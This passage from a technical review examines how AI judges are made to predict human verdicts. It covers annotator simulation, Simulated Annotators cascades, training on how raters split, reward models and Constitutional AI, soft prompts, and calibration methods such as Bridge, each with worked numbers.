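Reasons improved the predictions on both tasks, while the interface record made them worse than they were with verdicts alone. A click or a long pause can mean many things, and a spoken explanation is already in a form a language model can use. Reasons take about five times as long to collect per item as the interface record, but accuracy levelled off after four examples, so a designer may not need many.

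The largest gain over a zero-shot judge was 9.9 points, from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with reasons. It matched the annotators' harmlessness verdicts 58.1% of the time, up from 48.2% without examples. On helpfulness, the same setup raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 55.8%. Because this was among the best of 64 combinations, some of the gain may be luck. Across all combinations, the average gains were 2.8 and 1.4 points.

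To check that the examples conveyed something personal, He, Qi and colleagues replaced them with examples from other annotators. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, to about the level of the zero-shot judge or slightly below, so the benefit came from having the right person's record.

The benefit was still small. A rule that ignores the responses and always gives the person's most frequent verdict did about as well as the average simulation, with no statistically significant difference on either task. On the items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the simulations matched the annotator about 36% of the time. A random choice among three options would match 33% of the time, and a judge that predicts the majority would match 0% of the time.

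On the helpfulness task, people who often chose neutral were much harder to predict (the correlation between how often they chose it and accuracy was −0.89). People who often disagreed with the majority were also much harder to predict, on both tasks. A designer may want personal predictions most for these people, since a judge that predicts the majority already serves everyone else fairly well. He, Qi and colleagues didn't ask the annotators to judge the same items again, so it's unclear how much of the error comes from people being inconsistent.

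Reasons can also help by improving the written criteria. In their main study, He, Zhou and colleagues had six models label tutoring remarks and picked out the remarks on which the models disagreed most. The two experts labelled some of these and spent only a few hours explaining their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the explanations to rewrite the codebook, the document that defines the labels. Models matched the experts on 64.9% of 4,032 other remarks with the new codebook, compared with 57.8% with the codebook that the experts had revised themselves over six months.

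### Human opinions on the same case

A judge can also be given people's views on the situation it is judging. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), Tamber, Puri and colleagues collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on messages that AI assistants had written on a user's behalf. For each scenario, the annotators read two messages, marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, and explained their choices.

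The researchers carefully labelled 60 of the messages themselves and compared these labels with the verdicts of four AI judges. With no annotations in the prompt, the judges' average kappa was 0.45 for leaks and 0.29 for omissions. Showing the judges the annotations on the other message in the pair raised these averages to 0.54 and 0.37. Showing them the annotations on both messages, including the one they were judging, raised the averages to 0.59 and 0.47.

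A judge given both sets of annotations could reach these figures largely by copying. Taking the annotators' majority label, with no AI judge, gives a kappa of 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. The judges therefore added nothing on leaks, though they may have added something on omissions. Tamber and colleagues regard the version with annotations only on the other message as closer to real use, where the judge scores a new message that nobody has annotated.

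Annotations also made the judges more consistent with each other. On new messages from 12 test runs, the average kappa for leaks between two judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of better judging, since judges that read the same annotations will agree more even if the annotations are wrong.

Tamber and colleagues then trained small models using a judge with human annotations in its prompt. They told the judge to treat the annotations as "guidance, not ground truth" and to apply its own best judgment, so it was partly predicting the annotators' verdicts and partly giving its own. For Qwen3-8B, the share of messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything rose from 13% to 28%. It rose only to 18% when they instead used a reward model trained on the same people's verdicts. But the reward model did not learn from the written explanations or the omission labels, so the comparison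 doesn't show that putting annotations in the prompt is better in general.

### Simulated Annotators

In Simulated Annotators, Jung and colleagues used raters' past verdicts to decide when to trust a judge. The method dates from 2024 and works as follows:

1. Ask the model about the same pair several times, each time with examples from a different rater. Jung and colleagues mostly used five simulated raters with five examples each.
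2. Average the model's probabilities. If the five probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, the average is 0.75, so the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.75. Confidence drops when the simulated raters disagree.
3. Using a few hundred items with human verdicts, find the lowest confidence at which the judge still agrees with people often enough. This becomes the threshold.
4. Accept verdicts at or above the threshold and pass the rest to a stronger, more expensive judge, which has its own threshold. If the strongest judge is also unsure, leave the item unjudged.

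The threshold has to be chosen with an allowance for luck. Suppose the target is 90% agreement, so at most 10% disagreement is permitted. The judge has a confidence of at least 0.9 on 100 labelled items and disagrees with people on 4 of them. The upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate is about 8%, so this threshold passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 gives 200 items and 16 disagreements. The observed rate is only 8%, but the upper bound is about 11%, so this threshold fails. The search starts from high confidence and keeps the last threshold that passed.

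The resulting guarantee is

P(judge's verdict = human verdict | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the threshold and α the permitted rate of disagreement. If there are several raters, the human verdict is their majority verdict. The guarantee itself holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because an unlucky set of labelled items can produce a bad threshold. Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so they expected the method to miss its target in at most one run in ten.

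They tested this on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 labelled items. The cascade used Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo. The table shows results over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Items judged (%) | Runs that met the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo judges when at least 90% confident | 89.6 | 42.0 |
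| GPT-4-turbo, threshold with no allowance for luck | 57.7 | 47.5 |
| Full cascade | 55.7 | 90.8 |

The guarantee held, but the cascade left 44% of the items unjudged. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the cascade judged 63% of the items and met the target in 91% of runs. GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of those judgments.

The proof assumes that the labelled items and the new ones are random draws from the same source, so a threshold based on casual chat may fail on legal questions or with stricter raters. Jung and colleagues set the threshold on answers from some chatbots and applied it to answers from others, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. They didn't test it with a different kind of rater. The guarantee covers only the average across all accepted items, so agreement could be 97% on one topic and 75% on another. It also concerns only agreement,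 so a judge that makes the same mistakes as its raters can satisfy it.

It's less clear that the method works by simulating particular people. Jung and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a judge's confidence and how often it was right about the human verdict. On one benchmark, GPT-4-turbo's error was 0.217 when they used the probability it gave its own verdict, and 0.095 with Simulated Annotators. When they kept the examples but assigned the raters' choices at random, which removed any information about anyone's preferences, the error was 0.113, so about 85% of the improvement remained. On the summaries, about 75% remained. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking the same question in several contexts and noticing when the answer changes. Real verdicts added a smaller improvement, and using each rater's own verdicts was slightly better than using the majority's.

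### An item that splits raters 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of a large population prefers answer A and 40% prefers answer B. The majority label is A, and a correct forecast of the split is 60% for A. The model's own confidence that A is better could be any number. For example, if B contains a factual error that many readers will miss, the model could be 95% sure that A is better and also correctly forecast that 40% of people will choose B.

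Each output needs a different test. Researchers can check the majority label against the raters' majority and the forecast against the observed split, but they need an answer key to check the model's own confidence. If they score a judge against one randomly chosen rater, even a perfect judge will match that rater only 60% of the time on items like this one.

The majority also depends on the size of the panel. If five people from this population vote, A wins only 68% of the time. With 101 people, A wins about 98% of the time. A judge should therefore be much less confident of matching a small panel's majority than the population's.

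A model's own uncertainty is a common but weak guide to how much people will disagree. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested models that had been neither trained nor instructed to predict disagreement. They checked whether the probabilities a model gave to each possible verdict were more spread out on items where people disagreed. On 961 MT-Bench items with several human verdicts, the correlation for GPT-4o was between 0.19 and 0.27. On a second dataset, it was 0.36 for correctness and essentially zero for verbosity.

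The spread shrinks further when the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When GPT-4o compared MT-Bench answers, the average standard deviation of its verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. The model settles on one line of argument and then gives the verdict that follows from it, so it looks almost certain even about pairs that people disagree about. The probabilities are still useful. In 92 of 120 comparisons, Wang and colleagues picked the better answer more accurately by averaging over the possible verdicts than by taking the most likely one.

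The confidence from Simulated Annotators tended to be lower where people disagreed more. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of a set of chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on the items the cascade judged and 82% on those it left unjudged. The difference is useful for deciding which items to send to a person, but it is too small for the confidence to forecast how people will split.

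### Training towards the whole spread

A more direct approach is to train a judge on the split itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, did this with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared it with ordinary training on a single label, here the most frequent human verdict. Their training penalty for each item is

loss = w × KL(p, q) + (1 − w) × CE(r, q)

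where p is the human split, q the model's probabilities, and r the most frequent verdict. KL is the divergence introduced earlier, and it is zero when the model's probabilities equal the human split. CE, the cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the correct label. The weight w that worked best was about 0.8.

For the 60–40 item, training on the single label always pushes the model towards 100% for A. The KL penalty is zero if the model gives A 60%, about 0.02 at 70%, and about 0.56 at 95% (using natural logarithms). It therefore penalises overconfidence in A, even though A is the majority's choice.

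A handful of raters gives only a rough idea of the true split, so Chen and colleagues also kept shifting the human split during training, within a fixed distance, to the version that the model currently fitted worst. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. A lower divergence means a better match with the human split. In SNLI and MNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in SummEval it is to rate news summaries.

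| Dataset | Divergence, single label | Divergence, full split | Accuracy, single label (%) | Accuracy, full split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| MNLI | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| SummEval | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0 | 63.6 |

Training the model on how people's verdicts split made it much better at predicting disagreement, but not noticeably better or worse at picking the most common verdict. This training is therefore much more useful to a designer who needs to know which items divide people than to one who needs only the majority label.

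The gain was smallest on MT-Bench, probably because nearly half of its items have only one human verdict. For those items, the "split" is 100% for one answer, so the two kinds of training have the same target. In a separate test, training on the MT-Bench split without the shifting left the divergence at 0.83, so all of the improvement there came from the shifting. Chen and colleagues list the shortage of data as a main limitation, since most datasets have a single annotation per item.

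### When pooled labels make a judge look better than people

A judge scored against a pooled label, such as the median of several ratings, has the advantage over human raters described earlier. He, Shan and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. In one benchmark, six people rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to their code) explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4.

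On these contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. When the researchers scored each person against the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was no longer statistically significant.

Looking only at contested items also makes comparisons between human raters and an AI judge misleading. In a benchmark of code summaries, He, Shan and colleagues selected those that had received three different content scores from three raters. Agreement among the raters was close to zero because the summaries were chosen for their disagreement. GPT-4-turbo's verdicts played no part in the selection, and its agreement with the raters' median score was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python.

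To see how much of this lead came from the selection, the researchers held out one human rater, chose the items on which the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as if that person were the AI judge. The held-out rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo had a smaller lead in the same test, at 0.26 and 0.30. Every rater took a turn as the judge, so the human lead can't reflect better judgment, and neither can a similar lead for a model.

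Newer models didn't consistently do better. Over all 400 commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on the same ratings, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for a held-out person. The researchers reused the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage. A more capable model's own judgments may also be further from those of these six raters. On code readability, two systems that combine several GPT-5.4-mini agents scored 0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.40 for a held-out person, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

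He, Shan and colleagues propose a score that avoids pooling by comparing the judge with each rater separately. On its scale, random scoring gets 0 and the raters' agreement with one another gets 1. Items on which people agree closely count for more, so the contested half of the commit messages receives only 17% of the weight. This weighting makes the score less sensitive to noise in the ratings, but a poor test of a judge meant to predict disagreement.

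## Training or adjusting a judge to match human verdicts

Besides putting human verdicts in a prompt, a designer can train the judge on them. The designer can also leave the judge unchanged and use a small sample of human verdicts to convert its output into predictions of what people would decide. Both methods fit the result to the labels, so if people supplied the labels, the result is a prediction of human verdicts, even if the designer prompts the model to choose the better answer.

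### How a reward model learns human choices

A reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score, r. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person chose one and rejected the other. As Lambert explains, the standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. This gives each answer a positive strength p and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as p = exp(r) and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A), we get

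P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The probability of many independent choices is the product of their separate probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise, which for each pair is

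loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, which means it predicts that 73% of people will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Each training step shifts the scores towards the rater's choice, in proportion to the probability the model gave the other answer. That probability is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B. If 73% of raters choose A, the shifts cancel out and the difference between the scores stays at 1. If 90% choose A, the difference grows to about 2.2, where the model also predicts 90%.

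This loss depends only on the scores and the human choices, not on the quality of the answers. If raters prefer long answers, scores that rise with length reduce the loss even when the reward model's input includes an instruction to ignore length, so training will teach the model to disregard that instruction. The model learns the raters' mistakes in the same way, even if it could have spotted them. Later sections cover both problems.

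The standard reward model also has no information about who made each choice, so it predicts the choice of a rater drawn at random from the pool. If half the raters strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, a short answer and a long one will get the same score, as they would if nobody cared about length. And because every answer gets a single score, the model's predictions for A against B and B against C determine its prediction for A against C. If it predicts that 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, it has to predict that 88% prefer A to C. Real preferences don't have to follow this pattern, and Lambert describes the rule only as a useful approximation.

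### Labels from a model's own verdicts

The labels can also come from a language model, and the reward model then learns to predict that model's choices. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which Lambert describes in two parts. In the first, a model criticised and revised its own answers using principles Anthropic had written, for example that an answer shouldn't encourage violence, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. In the second, a model read a pair of answers along with some of the principles and decided which answer was better and fitted them more closely. These verdicts replaced human choices as the reward model's labels. People chose the principles, but the model decided what they implied for each pair, so it was answering an own-judgment question with written criteria.

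Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI, with an updated constitution. A newer, related method is the rubric reward, which uses separate criteria for each task. Lambert reprints a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include clarity and engaging language. During training, the model writes several answers, a judge scores them against the rubric, and the model is adjusted towards the highest-scoring answers. A language model often writes the rubric too, so people may supply neither the verdicts nor the criteria.

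Developers can train a judge without human verdicts. *J1* (Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) trained one with reinforcement learning on synthetic data alone. On some benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter judge beat DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, and an AI label at less than a cent. Lambert also gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are the reverse. Noise averages out as a developer collects more labels, but bias doesn't. If an AI judge picks the wrong answer in 5% of pairs because it favors bold text, it will make that mistake at the same rate in a million pairs as in a thousand.

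### Training on one researcher's ratings

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents short texts that argue for a position, along with critiques of them. The topics include philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which usually have no answer key. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, such as whether its claims are correct and how central a point it attacks, and then gave it an overall score. According to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), the dataset, called LMCA, has since grown to 1,461 critiques. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of them, so a judge trained on LMCA learns mostly one researcher's verdicts.

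One text in the dataset is an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It runs that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what somebody believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 mistakenly rated its strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1. According to another critique, which the raters scored between 0.95 and 1, the hidden moral claim is in the second premise.

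*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, tested whether ratings like these could improve a judge. It used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers prompted the model to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. They then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so 50% on 6 and 50% on 7 gave a rating of 6.5. Training the model to reason first would have required experts to write out good reasoning for every critique, which is far more work than rating it.

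The training target is a bell curve (a Gaussian) over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating:

target_k ∝ exp(−(k − y)² / (2s²))

loss = −Σ target_k × log p_k

Here y is the expert's rating on the digit scale, s is the width of the curve, and p_k is the probability the model gives to digit k. If y were 5 and s were 1, the target would be about 40% on 5, 24% each on 4 and 6, and 5% each on 3 and 7. A near miss therefore adds much less to the loss than a large error. If the loss had compared only the average with the expert's rating, the model could have matched a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9. The width s is an assumption about how uncertain a rating is, whereas the human splits that Chen and colleagues used for training came from observed disagreement.

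To score the judge, the researchers compared every pair of critiques of the same text. The error for a pair is zero if the judge ranks the two critiques in the same order as the expert, and otherwise it is the gap between the expert's two ratings. They averaged these errors over the pairs for each text and then over all texts. For example, if the expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the judge reverses the last two, the error for that text is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13.

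They repeated the training on five different splits of the data into training and test critiques. In all five, the trained judge had a lower error on the test critiques than the original model. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models could reason before answering and had their ratings averaged over three attempts.

Most of the improvement was on weak critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or below. The original model scored 29% of them at 0.9 or above, and the trained judge scored none that high. Among 42 equally weak critiques written by people, the share fell from 10% to zero. A judge that had merely learned to give fewer high scores would also have reached zero, but its ranking of the critiques wouldn't have improved.

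### What the rewrites and translations leave open

The judge might have learned to recognise a language model's writing and mark it down. Cooper and colleagues had warned that such a shortcut could produce good scores on LMCA, because its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. They had also deliberately included some model-written critiques that AI judges had overrated.

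*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* therefore tested the judge on rewritten critiques and on translations into Mandarin. The improvement should have shrunk on these versions if it depended on the original wording. It didn't shrink on the rewrites, and the judge gave each critique and its rewrite almost the same rating.

But the original model's ratings had hardly changed with rewriting either, even though it overrated weak critiques more often when a model had written them. Whatever caused the overrating probably survived the rewriting, as length, the order of the points or a typical kind of objection could. The trained judge may have learned to penalise that same feature instead of weighing the argument.

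Translation changes more of the wording, and in this test the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits. Three passes through the training data may not have been enough. When the researchers trained for twelve passes on one split, using 262 critiques instead of 343, the error fell in both languages.

| Ranking error on one split | Before training | 3 passes | 12 passes |
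|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The Mandarin result makes it unlikely that the judge relies on particular English phrases, though it comes from a single split. A stronger test would use critiques whose quality is the opposite of what their style suggests, such as excellent critiques by a language model and poor ones by the researchers who usually write good ones.

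It's also unclear whether the judge got better at assessing arguments in general or at predicting Cooper. Testing it against a different expert's ratings would help show which. Not all of the remaining error is worth removing, because human ratings are noisy. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 out of 100 on LMCA. A judge that scored well above that would probably be reproducing the raters' quirks.

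### Learning a panel's policy with a soft prompt

A judge can be trained without changing the model's weights. One way is to train a soft prompt. Before a language model processes text, it converts each word or part of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors placed before those of the text. Training adjusts these extra vectors directly, so they don't have to correspond to actual words.

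Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues trained soft prompts of 32 vectors for four small open models (*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning*, 2026). They used customers' conversations with shopping chatbots, with 9,615 replies for training and 1,941 for testing. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The target was the average of the three ratings, rounded to a whole number, so it represents the panel's overall policy rather than any one person's verdict. For example, ratings of 1, 5 and 5 become a 4, which nobody gave.

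Adding a soft prompt to a short written rubric raised every model's agreement with the panel on all three qualities. The largest gain was for Qwen 3.5 0.8B on bias, where Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.76 to 0.75. The low starting value suggests that the model was misusing the scale. Llama 3.1 8B had partly applied the toxicity scale backwards (5 means polite), and reversing its scores raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. Better instructions fixed many of these problems without training. When Qwen 3.5 9B received the longer guidelines written for the human raters, its alpha on toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76.

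The soft prompts still did better than the longer guidelines, so they conveyed more than how to read the scale. With them, Qwen 3.5 9B also beat two larger commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. That comparison slightly favors Qwen, because the GPT models received only the short rubric, and Janusko and colleagues used the test set to choose the better of two versions of each soft prompt.

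They then removed the written rubric and trained new soft prompts without it. Qwen 3.5 9B's agreement rose by 0.03 to 0.08 on all three qualities, although some of this may come from a change in how they read off the score. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement on toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58. Qwen no longer had a written question to answer, so the panel's ratings alone determined what it measured and how strictly.

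The soft prompts also improved all four toxicity judges on 940 statements from ToxiGen, a separate dataset with its own ratings, so what the judges had learned applied beyond this panel. Qwen 3.5 9B reached an alpha of 0.62 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.41.

### Converting one set of labels into another

A designer who can access a judge only through an online service usually can't train it in these ways. The designer can instead collect the judge's own verdicts and convert them into predictions using a small sample of human verdicts.

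van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, use a simple conversion that works even when the judge and the humans have different answer options. They write each label as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen option. They then find the matrix W that best turns the judge's rows, Z, into the human ones, Y:

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

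The constant λ is tiny and prevents numerical problems. Because each row contains a single 1, the formula amounts to counting. For each of the judge's labels, W gives the share of items on which the human chose each option, and the most common human option becomes the prediction. Suppose the judge calls 40 medical questions "non-serious" and a nurse calls 30 of those "not medical". The conversion then replaces every "non-serious" with "not medical". In the real data, a mismatch like this kept agreement with the nurse at 6–11%, and the conversion raised it to 68–80%.

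Agreement rose by an average of 142% across 29 tasks and three models, all now old, but that average is misleading. Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement rose by about 7% on the median task. Its average gain was 117%, but 103 of those points came from two tasks on which it started at about 5% agreement.

A conversion can also score well without using the judge's ratings. On the fluency of news summaries, agreement with people rose from below 5% to about 80% for all three models. If people gave 80% of the summaries the same rating, a rule that always predicted that rating would do equally well. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) included a constant baseline that used no information from the judge, and it matched the average human rating almost perfectly. The AI judges in that study predicted human ratings no better than a simple program that used only the words in the response.

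A judge can match the average human rating and still make the wrong decisions. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the judges' raw scores differed from the average human rating by a median of 1.2 points, and simple corrections reduced this to almost nothing. But the share of responses that scored at least 7, the threshold for acceptance, was still wrong by a median of about 11 percentage points. For example, if people give half the responses a 9 and the other half a 5, and the corrected judge gives every response a 7, both averages are 7, but the judge accepts all the responses when people would accept only half.

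Other methods match the whole distribution of scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts a method that converts each judge score to the human score at the same percentile. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) matches distributions so that scores stay comparable when a new judge model replaces an old one. As with the opinion surveys discussed earlier, a matching distribution doesn't show that the individual predictions are right. A conversion that keeps the judge's ranking of the items also can't fix errors in that ranking.

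Sometimes a designer needs only an average, for example to compare two versions of a chatbot. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats the judge as a noisy substitute for the human label, with a large set of items that only the judge has scored and a small set that both have scored. A common correction is

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the small set

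If the judge's average is 6.2 and people score the small set 0.5 points higher than the judge does, the corrected average is 6.7. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) applies this type of correction in a made-up example, where a judge that favors long answers is used to compare a normal chatbot with one that writes more plainly and briefly. The designer labels 15 randomly chosen answers from each version. The correction applies only to the comparison. The judge's individual verdicts remain as biased as before, so they would be a poor training reward.

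### The Bridge model

Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a conversion called Bridge that corrects individual verdicts and can also estimate where people and the judge differ. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, Z_h, for how much people like it. The judge's own score, Z_l, depends on this and on measurable features of the answer, X, such as its length:

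Z_l = β × Z_h + γ × X

The coefficient β measures how strongly the judge's score follows the human score, and γ measures how much a feature changes the judge's score when the human score stays the same. If γ is zero, the feature causes no systematic difference between the two scores.

Nobody can observe the human scores directly, so Polo and colleagues estimate the model in three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives to each possible verdict. They either read it from the model's output or have the model reason and answer 50 times, then count the verdicts.
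2. Turn those probabilities into a score. With two possible verdicts, the score is log(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 80% becomes 1.39. With more than two, find the scores and the cut-off points between verdicts that best reproduce the probabilities.
3. Rearrange the equation to Z_h = (Z_l − γX) / β. Then find the values of β, γ and the human cut-off points that make the recorded human verdicts most likely.

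The last step follows the same principle as training a reward model, but it estimates a few numbers instead of adjusting a whole language model. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that answer A is better, A is one unit longer than B, β is 2, γ is −1 and the cut-off is zero. The human score is then (1.39 + 1) / 2, or about 1.19, so 77% of people should prefer A. If length made no difference, the human score would be 0.69 and the prediction 67%.

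Polo and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, on BigGen Bench, in which people score answers on five levels, and Chatbot Arena, in which users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They converted the verdicts using 20 to 320 human labels and no features of the answers. On average, the converted verdicts were more accurate than the raw ones, and their probabilities were closer to what people chose.

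Putting the same labels into the prompt as examples helped much less, although Polo and colleagues tried this with only one model and at most 80 examples. Van den Burg and colleagues also found that examples changed average agreement by only about 1%, up or down depending on the model. At least with few labels and older models, the labels seem more useful for correcting the judge's output than as examples in its prompt.

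### What a fitted coefficient can show

Polo and colleagues then added features of the answers to the model. On Chatbot Arena, three features had statistically significant coefficients. A negative coefficient means people valued the feature more than the judge did, and a positive one means the reverse.

| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
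| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |

Length also had a negative coefficient for all six judges on BigGen Bench, although researchers often warn that AI judges overrate long answers. A judge can favor long answers and still have a negative coefficient if people favor them even more. Removing that judge's preference for length would make it worse at predicting human verdicts. Polo and colleagues argue that designers who want a judge to match human preferences should correct it relative to those preferences, not to an absolute standard.

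A predictive prompt hides this kind of difference. If a model predicts that 77% of people will prefer answer A, the designer can't tell whether that figure reflects the model's own judgment of A, a prediction that people will favor the longer answer, or both. In the worked example, Bridge starts with the judge's own 80%, lowers it to 67% with a general correction, and raises it to 77% with the length term. The designer can see how much length contributes and decide whether it should count. Someone building a product for these users might keep the length term, while someone measuring accuracy might not. The coefficient doesn't show whether people overvalue length or the judge undervalues it.

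The method may not even identify the right feature. Polo and colleagues tested it by using GPT-4o-mini to simulate human ratings and then deliberately biasing the judge. When they subtracted a feature directly from the judge's score, its coefficient fell by exactly 1, as the equation guarantees. In a more realistic test, they instructed the judge to give lower scores to answers with headers. The coefficient for headers was −1.0, with a standard error of 0.7, while the one for lists was −3.1, so someone who saw only those numbers would have attributed the bias to lists. Polo and colleagues note that the judge tended to penalise lists whichever feature they told it to mark down.

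Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that a related mistake can occur in a model where each criterion adds a fixed amount to the overall score. If real preferences are more complicated and some combinations of criteria are much more common than others, the less important of two criteria can get the larger coefficient. Polo and colleagues likewise describe their coefficients as associations, not causes. Before acting on a coefficient, a designer could test it by changing a single feature, such as replacing bold text with plain text, and checking whether people and the judge respond differently.

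## Whether prediction reduces the judge's bias or hides it

The length coefficients from Bridge compare judges with people, so a judge that ignores length looks biased if people reward it. The same judge may be fair when measured against how much credit length deserves. A judge is biased relative to the human verdict if a feature sways it more or less than it sways people, and biased relative to true quality if the feature sways it more or less than it should. Asking a judge to predict the human verdict instead of giving its own can reduce one of these biases and increase the other.

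### A worked model

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer by a fixed amount. Let b_h be the extra score people give the longer answer, and b_m the extra score the judge gives it. Call these the human's pull and the judge's pull. Length deserves no credit here, so the right pull is zero. If scores determine choices as they do in a reward model, a pull of 0.2 means choosing the longer answer 55% of the time, and a pull of 0.6 means choosing it 65% of the time.

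A judge that predicted people perfectly would have a pull of b_h. If some of its own view leaks into the prediction, its pull becomes a mixture:

b_p = (1 − w) × b_h + w × b_m

Here w is the share of the judge's own view that leaks into its prediction. At w = 0 the prediction is perfect, and at w = 1 the judge gives its own view. The numbers below are illustrative and use w = 0.5. Each of the last two columns gives two bias sizes, first for the judge's own verdict and then for its prediction.

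| Human's pull | Judge's own pull | Pull when predicting | Bias relative to people | Bias relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0 → 0.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0 |

In the first row, prediction helps by both standards. In the second, it introduces a bias of 0.1. In the third, a judge biased against long answers predicts the verdicts of people who favor them, and the two biases happen to cancel.

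Subtracting b_h from both sides of the formula gives b_p − b_h = w × (b_m − b_h), so prediction brings the judge closer to people whenever w is below 1. If both pulls are positive, it also brings the judge closer to true quality only when the judge's own pull is larger than the human's. In the Bridge results, people valued length more than all six judges did, so a predictive question would probably increase the pull of length for judges like those. Whether that counts as a new bias depends on whether the longer answers deserved the credit.

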